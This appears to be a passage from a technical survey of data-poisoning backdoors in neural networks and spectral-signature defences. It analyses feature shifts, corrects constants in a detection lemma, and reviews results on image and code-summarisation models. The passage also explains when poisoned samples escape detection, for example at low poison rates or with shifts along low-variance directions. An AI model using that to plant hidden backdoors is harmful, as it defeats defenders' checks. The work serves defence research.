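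Adding the vector reproduces the attack much better than subtracting it undoes the attack. Editing only the class token was less effective in both directions. Averaged over all models, adding the vector to that token gave 67.6% attack success, and subtracting it gave 21.3% accuracy. Steering could do better than these figures, because Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the strength of the edit. They also chose the layer where the combined effect of the two edits increased most from the previous layer, which may not be the layer where the effect was greatest.

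Removal from the weights works better than subtraction, but it failed for the Blended trigger on CIFAR-100. In the model with 5% poisoning, attack success fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, and accuracy on triggered images reached 22.8%. For every other attack, success fell below 5%.

Removal reduced overall clean accuracy only slightly, but it appears to have hurt the target class much more. The appendix lists recall, evidently for the target class, meaning the share of that class's clean test images that the model still recognises. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, removal cut this share from 90% to zero for TrojanNN, from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 91% to 70% for BadNets. Overall accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points in these models because the target is only one of 100 classes. The TrojanNN model's attack success rate of zero means little, since that model no longer recognised clean images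 of the target class either. The 55.7% accuracy it recovered on triggered images is more informative.

These results come from heavily poisoned networks. If the 5% is a fraction of the whole training set, the CIFAR-100 models had about 2,500 poisoned images and 500 clean images in the target class, so ε was about 5/6. A 1% rate on CIFAR-10 would match the running example, but some models with 1% poisoning reached only about 40–70% attack success, and the averages exclude those models.

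Depth has a similar effect to the one in convolutional networks. For fixed triggers, adding the all-token vector works best in the earliest layers. For WaNet, Bpp and InputAware, adding it in those layers doesn't reproduce the full attack. The class token also has a mean difference in the early layers, but adding it usually has no effect on the output. Attack success then rises sharply over two or three layers. For SSBA, this happens around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets.

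The class token picks up WaNet, SSBA and Bpp earlier than it picks up fixed triggers. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, this is because each patch contains enough of a faint distributed trigger for the model to detect it from that patch alone. A fixed pattern such as the Hello Kitty image in the Blended attack looks different in every patch, so the model needs a different detector at each position. Two smaller transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, behaved similarly with BadNets and WaNet on TinyImageNet.

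Karayalçin and colleagues report cosines between the backdoor direction and the feature shifts caused by small adversarial changes to the pixels, chosen to change the model's answer. Starting from triggered images, these changes moved late-layer features strongly against the backdoor direction, with cosines often below −0.5, whether or not the image regained its original label. Moving against the direction therefore isn't enough to restore the label. These cosines don't measure how well the trigger's own displacements agree with one another.

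### Adding the direction without testing its removal

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests only the easier edit at the feature level. It takes the mean difference from the 512 pooled features before the read-out in two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The test uses 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets trigger at 10% poisoning. Moving the features along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Between about 0.3 and 0.7 of the distance, the probability varied widely across images.

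The full distance for each image is the length of its displacement. The paper treats the end of this path as the image's triggered feature vector, but that is correct only if the image's displacement is parallel to the average. The paper predicts that most displacements have a large component along the average, but doesn't measure it. A high target probability doesn't prove that the two vectors match, because moving an image's features far enough toward those of birds could also make a clean network classify it as a bird.

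The same paper uses the direction to search for new triggers, rewarding pixel changes that produce the target label and move the features along the direction. This search succeeded on 99.8% of images for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the BadNets trigger. An ordinary adversarial search with the same limit on pixel changes, but without using the direction, succeeded on 99.9%. The ordinary search did at least as well in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack tested on ResNet-18, so success in finding new triggers is not evidence that the direction was needed.

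### Reconstructing the shift from clean images

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* estimates the average displacement without using the trigger at all. It looks for the shortest vector s that, when added to every clean feature vector in a reference set, makes the read-out choose class k. If wⱼ is the read-out's weight vector for class j, and the constant offsets are ignored, s must satisfy

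(wₖ − wⱼ)·(h(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0

for every image i and every other class j. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so on CIFAR-10 the problem reduces to nine constraints.

Solving this for each class gives ten vectors, and the one for the target class is unusually short. In six attacks on CIFAR-10, its length was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over classes, while the next shortest was at most 0.55 below. In a plot for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the target-class vector resembles the true average displacement, neuron by neuron. The resemblance suggests that much of the average displacement lies in directions the read-out uses. It doesn't show that individual displacements agree, because the calculation assumes that one vector moves every image.

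The paper then fine-tunes the network to give clean images their correct labels both with and without s added to their features. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this lowered average attack success from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. BadNets, the simplest trigger, had the highest remaining success rate, at 10.9%.

Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so this is less direct evidence than adding or subtracting a vector. Fine-Pruning, an older defence that removes neurons inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes, cut WaNet to 0.8% and the input-aware attack to 0.3% without estimating the shift, but left BadNets at 100% and Blend at 14.0%. The new method cut Blend to 1.7%. Its advantage over Fine-Pruning on these attacks was largest for the fixed triggers, so the vector may matter there.

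### Why a consistent shift need not separate the classes

These tests concern δ, but a detector that inspects the bird label depends on Δ. Suppose clean airplanes have mean features (0, 0), birds have mean (6, 0), and both groups have the same spread. If the trigger adds exactly (6, 0) to every airplane, the mean cosine and the explained share are both 1. With a suitable read-out, adding this vector to airplanes changes their classification to bird, and subtracting it changes the classification back. Yet the triggered airplanes have the same mean and spread as the birds, so Δ = 0 and no method based on means or variances can separate them.

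If the trigger adds (6, 5) instead, the mean shift is (0, 5), which does not affect a read-out that uses only the first coordinate. The (6, 0) part of the displacement then causes the attack, and the (0, 5) part lets a detector find it. An experiment that edits the first part gives no information about the second.

Real networks may come close to this situation. Removing the backdoor direction from a transformer sometimes destroyed its ability to recognise clean images of the target class, which suggests that the trigger moves images along features the model uses for that class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes clean features as a cloud that is thin along the backdoor direction, but only after leaving out the images that really belong to the target class, which are the ones a detector must separate from the poisoned samples.

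## The target class as a mixture of two components

A detector based on singular vectors reduces the pooled feature vectors of the target class to a mean and a covariance matrix. Both follow exactly from the two components. Let the clean component D have mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and let the poisoned component W have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W, so that Δ = μ_W − μ_D. The pooled class F then has mean

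μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W = μ_D + εΔ.

At ε = 1/11, the poisoned samples pull the class mean one eleventh of the way from the clean mean towards their own.

The covariance of the class measures spread around μ_F, which is neither component's own mean. The clean mean lies ε‖Δ‖ away from μ_F, so the spread of the clean points around μ_F is Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ. The poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ away on the other side, so the spread of the poisoned points is Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two by 1 − ε and ε and adding them gives an identity that Tran and colleagues use in proving their theorem:

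Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The terms (1 − ε)Σ_D and εΣ_W sum to a weighted average of the spread within each component. In the running example, the poisoned samples' spread has a weight of only one eleventh. The term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ is the variance due to the difference between the means. Along a unit vector u, it adds ε(1 − ε)(u·Δ)², which is zero when u is perpendicular to Δ and reaches its maximum, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², when u is parallel to Δ. This maximum is the between-component variance.

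Suppose a class has ten clean points on a line, with mean 0 and variance 4, and one poisoned point at 11. The class mean is 1. The spread of the clean points contributes 40/11 ≈ 3.6 to the class variance, and the poisoned point has no spread to add. The distance between the two means contributes (10/121) × 121 = 10, for a total of 13.6. The poisoned point accounts for 10/11 of that 10, because it lies 10 from the class mean while the clean mean lies only 1 away. This is why scoring points by their squared distance from the class mean can pick out a small group.

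The factor ε(1 − ε) is the same whether the share is 10% or 90%, so the between-component variance doesn't show which component is poisoned.

### What the mean shift contains

If μ_S is the mean feature vector of the source images without the trigger, the earlier split of Δ into the average displacement and the ordinary class difference becomes

Δ = E[δ] + (μ_S − μ_D).

The formula doesn't require the displacements to agree with one another, since E[δ] exists however much they vary.

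The two parts of Δ usually cancel to some extent. The class gap μ_S − μ_D points from the birds to the airplanes, while the trigger has to move airplanes to where the read-out classifies them as birds. In the earlier example, the displacement was (6, 5) and the class gap was (−6, 0), so Δ was only (0, 5). The length of Δ therefore doesn't determine the length of the displacement.

How much of the gap remains depends on how far the trigger has to move an image. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* argues that backdoor training moves the target class's decision boundary closer to the clean images of other classes, so a smaller shift is enough to change the label. If so, a triggered airplane can cross the boundary and still be some distance from the birds, so Δ includes part of the original gap.

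The gap disappears in a clean-label attack, where the attacker adds the trigger only to images that really belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) covers both this case and the usual one with false labels. If the attacker picks the images at random, μ_S = μ_D and Δ equals E[δ]. In practice, the attacker often also changes the images in other ways. In the clean-label attacks that Hayase and colleagues tested, the attacker first distorts the images to make them hard to classify, which also contributes to Δ.

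### Poison from several source classes

An attacker who wants the trigger to work on any image can take poisoned samples from every class except the target. The covariance identity still holds with two components, but the poisoned component is now itself a mixture. Its mean μ_W is the weighted average of the mean triggered features of the source groups, and

Σ_W = (average covariance within the source groups) + (covariance of the group means).

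Differences between the sources therefore contribute to Σ_W only in proportion to ε. If two equally sized source groups have triggered means 40 units apart, the separation adds a variance of 400 to the poisoned component along the line joining the means, but only about 36 to the whole class when ε = 1/11.

Using more source classes can also shorten the mean shift. Suppose the ten class means of a CIFAR-10 network all lie at the same distance g from one another and the trigger adds the same vector to every image. With one source class, the class gap has length g. With nine source classes contributing equally, the gap runs from the target mean to the average of the other nine means, a length of about 0.75g. The squared length falls from g² to about 0.56g², and the other 0.44g² becomes variance within the poisoned component, divided over eight directions.

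All this assumes that triggered images keep the differences between their source classes. If the trigger overrides the image content, the source groups merge. The evidence is mixed. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) plots the first two principal components of a backdoored network's features for triggered traffic signs from two source classes. The two groups overlapped, but both stayed apart from the clean signs of the target class. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) plots features from CIFAR-10 networks under five attacks and describes the poisoned samples as one new cluster beside the clusters of the ordinary classes.

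By contrast, when Chen and colleagues merged handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s into one target class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s, the poisoned samples lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s in a plot of three principal components. This suggests that much of the class gap had survived. Splitting the class into two clusters separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.9% accuracy, and two similar tests on digits and road signs gave 99.97% and 100%. As both accounts predict, the split followed the distance from the clean target images and not the differences among the sources. Deciding between the accounts would require measuring μ_S, μ_D and E[δ] in the same network, and neither paper gives those figures. A plot of two or three principal components can also hide separation in other directions.

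The number of source classes affects what the network learns, too. Tang and colleagues trained networks on German traffic signs with 200 poisoned samples from a single source class. The trigger then sent 99.6% of source-class images to the target, but only 54.6% of images across all classes. Raising the number of samples to 2,000 from that one class brought the second figure to 67.1%, while 2,000 samples from ten classes brought it to 95.8%. A displacement that is large enough for one source class may therefore be too short, or point the wrong way, for another. (An attacker can also split the poisoned component by using several triggers, which creates several shifts.)

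### Where the Gaussian assumption enters

The covariance identity holds for any two distributions with finite covariances. It also holds exactly for a finite set of feature vectors if each covariance is computed by dividing by the number of points in its group.

Tran and colleagues' theorem uses the distance between the means and an upper limit on the variance of both components in every direction. It applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the fraction of points that can lie far from the mean of any distribution with a given variance. The result is general but loose. If two components have means three standard deviations apart along some direction, and a detector cuts halfway between them, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 31% of each component to fall on the wrong side. If both components are Gaussian, the figure is 6.7%.

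A method needs stronger assumptions when it must estimate the components from the pooled data. Hayase and colleagues estimate the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated class. Their guarantee requires the clean data to be Gaussian but allows the poisoned points to lie anywhere. They acknowledge that real features can be heavy-tailed in the directions where the class varies least, meaning that extreme values occur more often than in a Gaussian.

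Tang and colleagues assume more. They treat each feature vector as the mean of its group plus a random variation, and take the variation to be Gaussian with the same covariance in every group. Their test then asks whether two such groups fit a class much better than one. With equal covariances the identity shortens to

Σ_F = Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

A trigger that moves every airplane by the same vector doesn't guarantee equal covariances. The triggered airplanes keep the spread of airplanes, so Σ_W equals the source class's covariance, which equals Σ_D only if birds and airplanes vary in the same way. Tang and colleagues defend this assumption for faces and traffic signs, where lighting and pose change every class alike, but it is less obvious for birds and airplanes. If the displacements vary from image to image, Σ_W can be larger or smaller than the source covariance, and it is zero when every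 triggered image lands on the same point.

### Recovering the shift from published figures

Tran and colleagues don't report Δ, but we can calculate its length from the statistics they publish for two attacks, one with airplanes labelled "bird" and the other with cars labelled "cat". For each attack, they give the distance the class mean moves when the poisoned samples are added to the clean ones, and the three largest singular values before and after. The calculations below use those figures.

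The calculation assumes 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The paper doesn't give a poison count with the statistics, but one of its plots uses 500, and Tran and colleagues remark that 250 were too few to implant these two backdoors reliably. The identity also rules out 250, because the between-component variance for the birds would then be 767, more than the total variance of 496 along the class's longest axis. By the same test, the cat attack must have used at least 411 poisoned images.

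The class mean moves by ε‖Δ‖, which is 6.194 for the birds. So ‖Δ‖ = 11 × 6.194 ≈ 68.13, and the between-component variance is (10/121) × 68.13² ≈ 384. Dividing a squared singular value of the centred feature matrix by the number of points gives the variance along one direction, because the squared singular value is the sum of the points' squared positions along that direction. The largest singular value for the clean birds is 1,194, so the corresponding variance is 1,194²/5,000 ≈ 285.

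| Quantity | Birds and triggered airplanes | Cats and triggered cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reported movement of the class mean | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Length of Δ | 68 | 81 |
| Between-component variance | 384 | 539 |
| Three largest variances, clean class | 285, 249, 187 | 207, 159, 154 |
| The same, multiplied by 1 − ε | 259, 226, 170 | 188, 145, 140 |
| Three largest variances, pooled class | 473, 265, 232 | 645, 193, 152 |

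The pooled bird class's second and third variances, 265 and 232, are close to the clean class's first and second variances scaled by 1 − ε, 259 and 226. For the cats, the pooled variances are 193 and 152, and the scaled clean variances are 188 and 145. In both cases the poisoned samples add one direction of large variance and leave the rest of the spectrum almost unchanged, as the identity predicts when εΣ_W is small.

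The calculation depends on what the singular values describe. The paper's text says they belong to the centred matrix of feature vectors, while the table's caption says they belong to its covariance matrix. If the caption were right, the printed numbers would already be variances. The triggered cars would then need a variance of at least 4,600 in some direction, more than four times the largest variance of the clean cats. The text's version gives a much more natural picture. (The clean row for the cats carries the label "Cats + cars", but it has no entry for a shift, so it evidently describes the cats alone.)

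The figures also limit the possible shapes of the two components. The pooled bird class has a variance of at most 473 in any direction, and the distance between the means accounts for 384 of the variance along Δ. That leaves at most 90 for the spread within the components, so the clean birds have a variance of at most 99 along Δ, about a third of the 285 along their longest axis. For the cats, the limit is 117, compared with 207 along their longest axis. In both networks, the poisoned samples are shifted in a direction where the clean samples vary fairly little. This is why the shift stands out in the spectrum, even though it is shorter than Tran and colleagues' theorem requires for guaranteed detection.

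The small mismatches in the spectrum show that neither the triggered airplanes nor the triggered cars had collapsed to a single point at this layer. Adding variance along a single direction can't push the second-largest variance of a class above its previous largest. The clean birds contribute at most 259 of the observed 265, so the triggered airplanes must contribute the other 5.5. Their variance is weighted by one eleventh, so it must be at least 61 in some direction. The same argument applied to the cats' third-largest variance gives at least 80 for the triggered cars.

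The published lengths of the mean vectors determine the angle between Δ and the clean class mean. Its cosine is about −0.02 for the birds and −0.003 for the cats, so the shift is almost perpendicular to the average clean feature vector. The triggered airplanes still have a longer mean vector than the birds, about 103 compared with 79. This fits Tran and colleagues' observation that the lengths of individual feature vectors only partly separate the two groups.

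These numbers support the claim that the poisoned samples have a mean far enough from the clean mean to dominate the variance of the class. They are much weaker evidence that the trigger moves every image by the same vector. Any small group with a distant mean adds one high-variance direction, because the term containing ΔΔᵀ always has rank one. The 500 displacements could differ widely and produce the same table, as long as their differences didn't increase Σ_W too much. It also remains unknown how much of Δ comes from displacement and how much from the class gap.

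Means and covariances also don't determine the shape of each component. The poisoned airplanes could form one round cloud, two tight clumps or a long thin streak and still have the same Σ_W. The clean birds could also contain several groups. A reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues raised this objection, noting that a class such as "mammals" might contain bears, dogs and cats. The covariance identity also applies to two kinds of clean image, so a large leading singular value could come from a natural division within a class. In the published paper, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class and poisoned it with cars, and their method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Cats and dogs were evidently too close together in those networks to make the method fail, but the groups in a more varied class might be farther apart.

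## When the top singular vector finds the shift

In the bird network, 500 triggered airplanes raised the largest variance of the class from 285 to 473, in a direction that must lie fairly close to Δ. A defender who computes that direction from the pooled class can score every image along it. Tran and colleagues built their detection method on this idea:

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poisoned samples included.
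2. For each label, compute the feature vectors of all images with that label and subtract their mean μ_F.
3. Compute the top singular vector v of the centred feature vectors.
4. Give each image the score (v·(h(x) − μ_F))², its squared position along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each label, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender considers possible.
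6. Retrain the network from new random weights.

The defender must square the position because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the defender can't know which end of v the poisoned samples occupy. The defender also doesn't need to know the target class, because the procedure treats every label alike, but this means discarding clean data. In the running example, the method removes 750 images from each of ten labels, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean.

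### What the lemma promises

Call the clean component D and the poisoned component W, as before. Tran and colleagues define the two as ε-spectrally separable if some cut-off t satisfies both

Pr_D[|v·(X − μ_F)| > t] < ε and Pr_W[|v·(X − μ_F)| < t] < ε.

Few clean samples then score above the cut-off, and few poisoned samples score below it. The definition is too weak to support the paper's claim that removing the highest-scoring fraction ε would almost certainly remove all the poison. With ε = 1/11, it allows 454 clean birds above the cut-off and 45 triggered airplanes below it. If those 454 birds had the highest scores, removing the top 750 images would catch only 296 of the 500 airplanes. Removing 954 would guarantee catching at least 455.

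The central lemma gives a sufficient condition. If neither component has a variance above σ² in any direction, ε is below 1/2, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the components are ε-spectrally separable. Rarer poison therefore needs a longer shift, by a factor of ten for every hundredfold cut in ε.

### The proof

The proof starts from the covariance identity, which implies that the pooled class has variance at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least as large.

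This step comes from robust statistics, where the usual aim is to estimate a mean from data that include outliers. The University of Washington's lecture notes *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) give the general principle that a few outliers can't move the mean far without creating a large eigenvalue. When poisoned examples are added to a class, its mean moves by ε‖Δ‖, so the top variance is at least (1 − ε)/ε times the square of that movement. For the birds, this lower limit is the between-component variance of 384. A small top eigenvalue therefore proves that the mean hasn't moved much. That is enough for estimating a mean, but not for ruling out a backdoor, which can do harm even when Δ = 0.

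Next, let m = |v·Δ| be the distance between the two component means as measured along v. The within-component covariance contributes at most σ² to the variance along v, and the shift contributes ε(1 − ε)m². Combining this upper limit with the lower one gives

m² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

So v can't be perpendicular to a long shift. Under the lemma's condition, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so m² ≥ 4σ²/ε. *VLMGuard* (2024), which uses the same decomposition to detect malicious prompts to models that read images and text, bounds the top eigenvector's alignment with the mean difference in the same way.

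The last step applies Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction σ²/k² of either component lies more than k from its own mean along v. The clean mean lies εm from the class mean, so setting the cut-off at

t = εm + σ/√ε

leaves at most a fraction ε of the clean samples beyond it. The poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)m from the class mean. A poisoned sample must therefore stray by at least (1 − ε)m − t = (1 − 2ε)m − σ/√ε from its own mean to fall inside the cut-off. Writing m = ασ/√ε, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of such samples to

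ε / ((1 − 2ε)α − 1)²,

provided that (1 − 2ε)α is greater than 1.

### Correcting the constants

The published bound is ε/(α − 1)², without the factor 1 − 2ε. The factor arises because the score measures distance from the class mean, which the poisoned inputs shift towards their own mean. Along v, the poisoned mean is only (1 − 2ε)m farther from the class mean than the clean mean is. At ε = 1/2 the two are equally far away, and the score can't separate them, whatever the length of Δ.

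The paper also makes a harmless error in the other direction by stating the alignment result as m² ≥ 2σ²/ε, though its proof gives 4σ²/ε. The stated version would make α = √2 and the published bound about 5.8ε, which is too weak to prove the lemma. The proof's version gives α = 2, which makes the published bound exactly ε.

Restoring the missing factor changes the condition to ‖Δ‖² ≥ Kσ²/ε, where

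K = 4/(1 − 2ε)² + 1/(1 − ε).

This is about 5.2 at a mixture share of 1%, 7.1 at the running example's 1/11, 12.4 at 20% and 102 at 40%. The published value of 6 is large enough for shares up to about 5%. At 1/11, with ‖Δ‖² exactly at the published limit, the corrected argument shows only that at most 13.8% of poisoned samples fall inside the cut-off, rather than the stated 9.1%. The lemma may still hold there, because Chebyshev's inequality is loose.

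When the poisoned share ε is large, a squared mean shift of 6/ε times the variance does not guarantee separation. Suppose ε = 0.4 and the features lie on a line, with clean points split equally between −1 and 1 and poisoned points split equally between 2.87 and 4.87. Both variances are 1 and ‖Δ‖² is 15, exactly 6/0.4. The class mean is 1.55, so the clean points lie 2.55 and 0.55 away from it and the poisoned points 1.32 and 3.32. A cut-off that leaves fewer than 40% of the clean points outside must be at least 2.55, and then half of the poisoned points fall inside. The two groups don't overlap on the line, so the direction is right, and the problem comes only from scoring points by their squared distance from the class mean.

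### Finding the direction and separating the samples

The lemma combines two requirements that are better treated separately. The top singular vector v must point roughly along the mean shift Δ, and the clean and poisoned samples must barely overlap when projected onto v.

The requirement on direction has an exact form when both components have the same covariance Σ and Δ lies along one of its eigenvectors. Let s² be the within-component variance along Δ and λ₁ the largest variance in Σ. Since Σ_F = Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, applying Σ_F to the unit vector û along Δ gives

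Σ_F û = (s² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²) û.

Every other eigenvector of Σ is perpendicular to Δ, so the extra term leaves it and its variance unchanged. The poison raises one variance and rotates nothing. The top singular vector is therefore exactly û if

s² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > λ₁,

and is otherwise exactly perpendicular to Δ, in which case the scores contain no trace of the shift.

If Δ is slightly tilted from the short axis of the cloud, the top singular vector turns toward it gradually as the between-component variance grows. Suppose the cloud has variance 4 along its long axis and 1 across it, and Δ lies 10° from the short axis. With a between-component variance of 2, the top vector is 64° from Δ. At 3, where the vector would switch abruptly if there were no tilt, the angle is 40°, and at 4 it is about 20°. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the limiting case, where the angle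 goes to zero and the positions along v gather around two values, one per component, as the within-component variances become negligible beside ‖Δ‖².

How much the components overlap depends on a different ratio, ‖Δ‖/s, which is the number of standard deviations between their means along Δ. This ratio does not depend on how rare the poison is or how widely the class varies in other directions. If each component has variance 1 in every direction, a shift of length 1 makes the total variance greatest along Δ, so the top singular vector would find that direction given an unlimited sample. But if the components are Gaussian, 31% of each lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the means. The top vector can also miss the shift when the components hardly overlap. With s = 1, λ₁ = 100, ‖Δ‖ = 10 and ε = 1/11, the means are ten standard deviations apart, but the variance along Δ is only about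 9.3, well below λ₁, so the top vector points elsewhere.

Statisticians knew of this problem long before research on backdoors began. Chang (1983) proved in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal* that, for a mixture of two normal distributions, the principal components with the largest eigenvalues don't necessarily carry the most information about the separation.

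### The bird and cat networks

The statistics published for the two 2018 attacks are enough to check both requirements, again assuming 500 poisoned images. For the birds, σ² must be at least 285, so the lemma requires a ‖Δ‖² of about 18,800. The measured value is about 4,640, a quarter of that.

Yet v points roughly along Δ. The variance along any direction is a weighted average of the pooled eigenvalues, where each weight is the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the corresponding eigenvector. The pooled variance along Δ is at least 384. The largest eigenvalue is 473 and the others are at most 265, so the weight on the largest must be at least (384 − 265)/(473 − 265) ≈ 0.57. This weight is the squared cosine of the angle between v and Δ, so the angle is at most 41°. This bound needs no assumption about the shape of either component.

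| Quantity | Birds and triggered airplanes | Cats and triggered cars |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ‖Δ‖² | 4,640 | 6,520 |
| ‖Δ‖² required by the lemma | 18,800 | 13,700 |
| Required with the corrected constant | 22,200 | 16,100 |
| Greatest possible angle between v and Δ | 41° | 29° |
| Distance between means along v, in pooled within-component standard deviations | 3.2 to 7.2 | 4.6 to 7.8 |

The lower ends of the ranges in the last row correspond to the greatest possible angle and the upper ends to perfect alignment. Even the lowest figure implies fairly little overlap. If both components were Gaussian with the pooled variance, about 5% of each would lie beyond the midpoint. So the lemma's condition, with the corrected constant, is sufficient but far from necessary. It has to cover a clean class with its largest variance along v and the worst distribution that Chebyshev's inequality allows,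 but these networks have neither.

### How much poison the method needs

The switch condition also predicts how rare the poison must be for the top singular vector to miss it. If Δ lies along an eigenvector, the birds' within-component variance along it is 473 − 384 ≈ 90. If Δ and the rest of the cloud stay fixed, the variance along Δ falls below 285 when ε falls below about 4.4%, or 230 poisoned images. For the cats, the same calculation gives 1.6%, or 80 images.

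Holding Δ fixed is unrealistic, because training on fewer poisoned samples produces a different network. In both the one-step linear calculation and Seddik and Seddik's model, the response learned from rare poison is proportional to the poison's share of the training data. If all of Δ shrank in proportion to ε, the between-component variance would fall roughly as ε³, and the switch for birds would occur at about 7%, or 390 images.

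That is probably too pessimistic. A network that fits its training labels must move the poisoned images across the decision boundary, however few there are, and part of Δ comes from the ordinary difference between airplanes and birds. The change also doesn't always go the same way. In Flynn and colleagues' squared-loss theory, more poison can weaken the learned response to a strong trigger, and it always reduces the weight on the ordinary difference between the classes. Their model has no hidden features, but if a deep network behaved similarly, both parts of Δ would change with ε.

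The removal results from 2018 suggest that Δ did not shrink in proportion. Tran and colleagues ran 18 attacks on a residual network, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. In the hardest case, a bird attack that is apparently the running example, 57 poisoned images remained after removal in the version with 250, and 7 remained in the version with 500. The method therefore removed 193 of the 250, while removing 375 images at random from that class would have removed about 18. If Δ had shrunk in proportion, the variance along it would have been about 147, far below the clean class's 285, and the top vector should have missed the poison.

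With 500 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in 11 of the 18 attacks and left at most 7 in the rest. With 250, it removed all of them in 9 attacks, and generally left fewer when the attack was stronger. At most one poisoned image remained in each of the 12 attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time before removal, while between 1 and 57 remained in the six that succeeded less than 90% of the time. The mean-shift account predicts this pattern, because a network that responds only weakly to the trigger would produce a short displacement. A second architecture, VGG, showed a similar pattern with 500 poisoned images. The most that remained was 23, in an attack that had succeeded 83.5% of the time.

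In all 36 runs, retraining brought the residual network's attack success rate to within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Even in the run where 57 poisoned samples remained, the rate fell to 2.0%. The method can therefore miss some poisoned samples and still work, as long as too few remain to implant the backdoor again.

Hayase and colleagues also ran their one-pixel attack on the deer class with fewer poisoned trucks.

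| Poisoned images | Mixture share ε | Removed along the top vector | Attack success before removal | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 471 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| 250 | 4.8% | 103 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| 125 | 2.4% | 0 | 62.7% | 83.4% |
| 62 | 1.2% | 0 | 33.1% | 51.9% |

The method stops working while the attack still works, as the switch condition allows. With 125 poisoned images, removing as many images at random as the method did would have caught four or five. The poisoned trucks must therefore have lain nearer the middle of the class along v than many of the clean deer, because v, the direction of greatest variance, reflected variation among the deer.

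Attack success rose after the two failed removals, and Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean images. But in the case with 125 poisoned images, removal raised their share of the mixture only from 2.44% to 2.53%, so differences between training runs may explain much of the rise.

No single threshold in ε applies to every pair of classes. For nine other pairs of source and target classes, each with 500 poisoned images, the method removed from 195 (cars labelled "horse") to 491 (cats labelled "ship" and ships labelled "frog"). Reported attack success was above 95% in all nine. (Two of the pairs have identical figures before removal, so one set may be a copying error.) With 125 poisoned images, the method removed at most 15 for eight of the pairs but 94 for birds labelled "dog". The switch condition allows such differences because λ₁, s² and ‖Δ‖ all depend on the classes.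 Testing it properly would require measuring all three in the same networks, and Hayase and colleagues don't report them.

### Simpler statistics and a more varied class

Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of the feature vectors separate the two groups only partly, and that positions along a random direction do not separate them usefully.

Under the mixture model, a random direction in d dimensions captures on average only 1/d of ‖Δ‖², while the class's variance along it is on average the mean of all d variances. Separation along a random direction therefore depends on how ‖Δ‖² compares with the variance summed over all directions. Along Δ itself, separation depends on how ‖Δ‖² compares with s² alone. Length has a related weakness, since it mixes the shift's contribution with variation in all the other directions.

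The method still failed on raw pixels when Tran and colleagues turned off data augmentation, so that no random flips or translations moved the trigger.

The method removed every triggered car from "pets", a merged class of cats and dogs. When triggered pets were labelled as cars instead, at most six poisoned images remained.

By the covariance identity, if the clean pets are equal numbers of cats and dogs whose means lie a distance g apart, the difference between them adds a variance of g²/4. The cars, a poisoned component with ε = 1/11, add only about ‖Δ‖²/12. Ignoring the other variances, the top singular vector would have pointed along the line from cats to dogs if g had exceeded about 0.57‖Δ‖. The method's success suggests that g was smaller than that, which is plausible because training a network to give cats and dogs the same label doesn't reward separating them.

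### Several vectors, and models of code

If the shift has only the fifth-largest variance in a class, the top singular vector misses it, but a score that sums squared projections onto the first ten vectors includes it. When the shift lies along an eigenvector, the variance in that direction then needs to exceed only the tenth-largest variance instead of λ₁. However, the other nine directions add clean variation to every score.

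*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on models that summarise code. The nine attacks combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Each attack was tested with 28 settings, which varied the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, the share of data removed (10% or 15%) and the model that supplied the features. In two thirds of the attacks, the commonly used settings were not the best, and the best setting lowered attack success by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. For a trigger of randomly generated dead code at 5% poisoning, attack success after the defence was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best ones.

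These gains are an upper limit, because a defender can't choose among the 28 settings by checking which one defeated the attack. Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned samples removed poorly predicted attack success after retraining. One likely reason is that all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, even at 1% poisoning, so leaving a few poisoned samples behind is much riskier than it was in the 2018 image networks.

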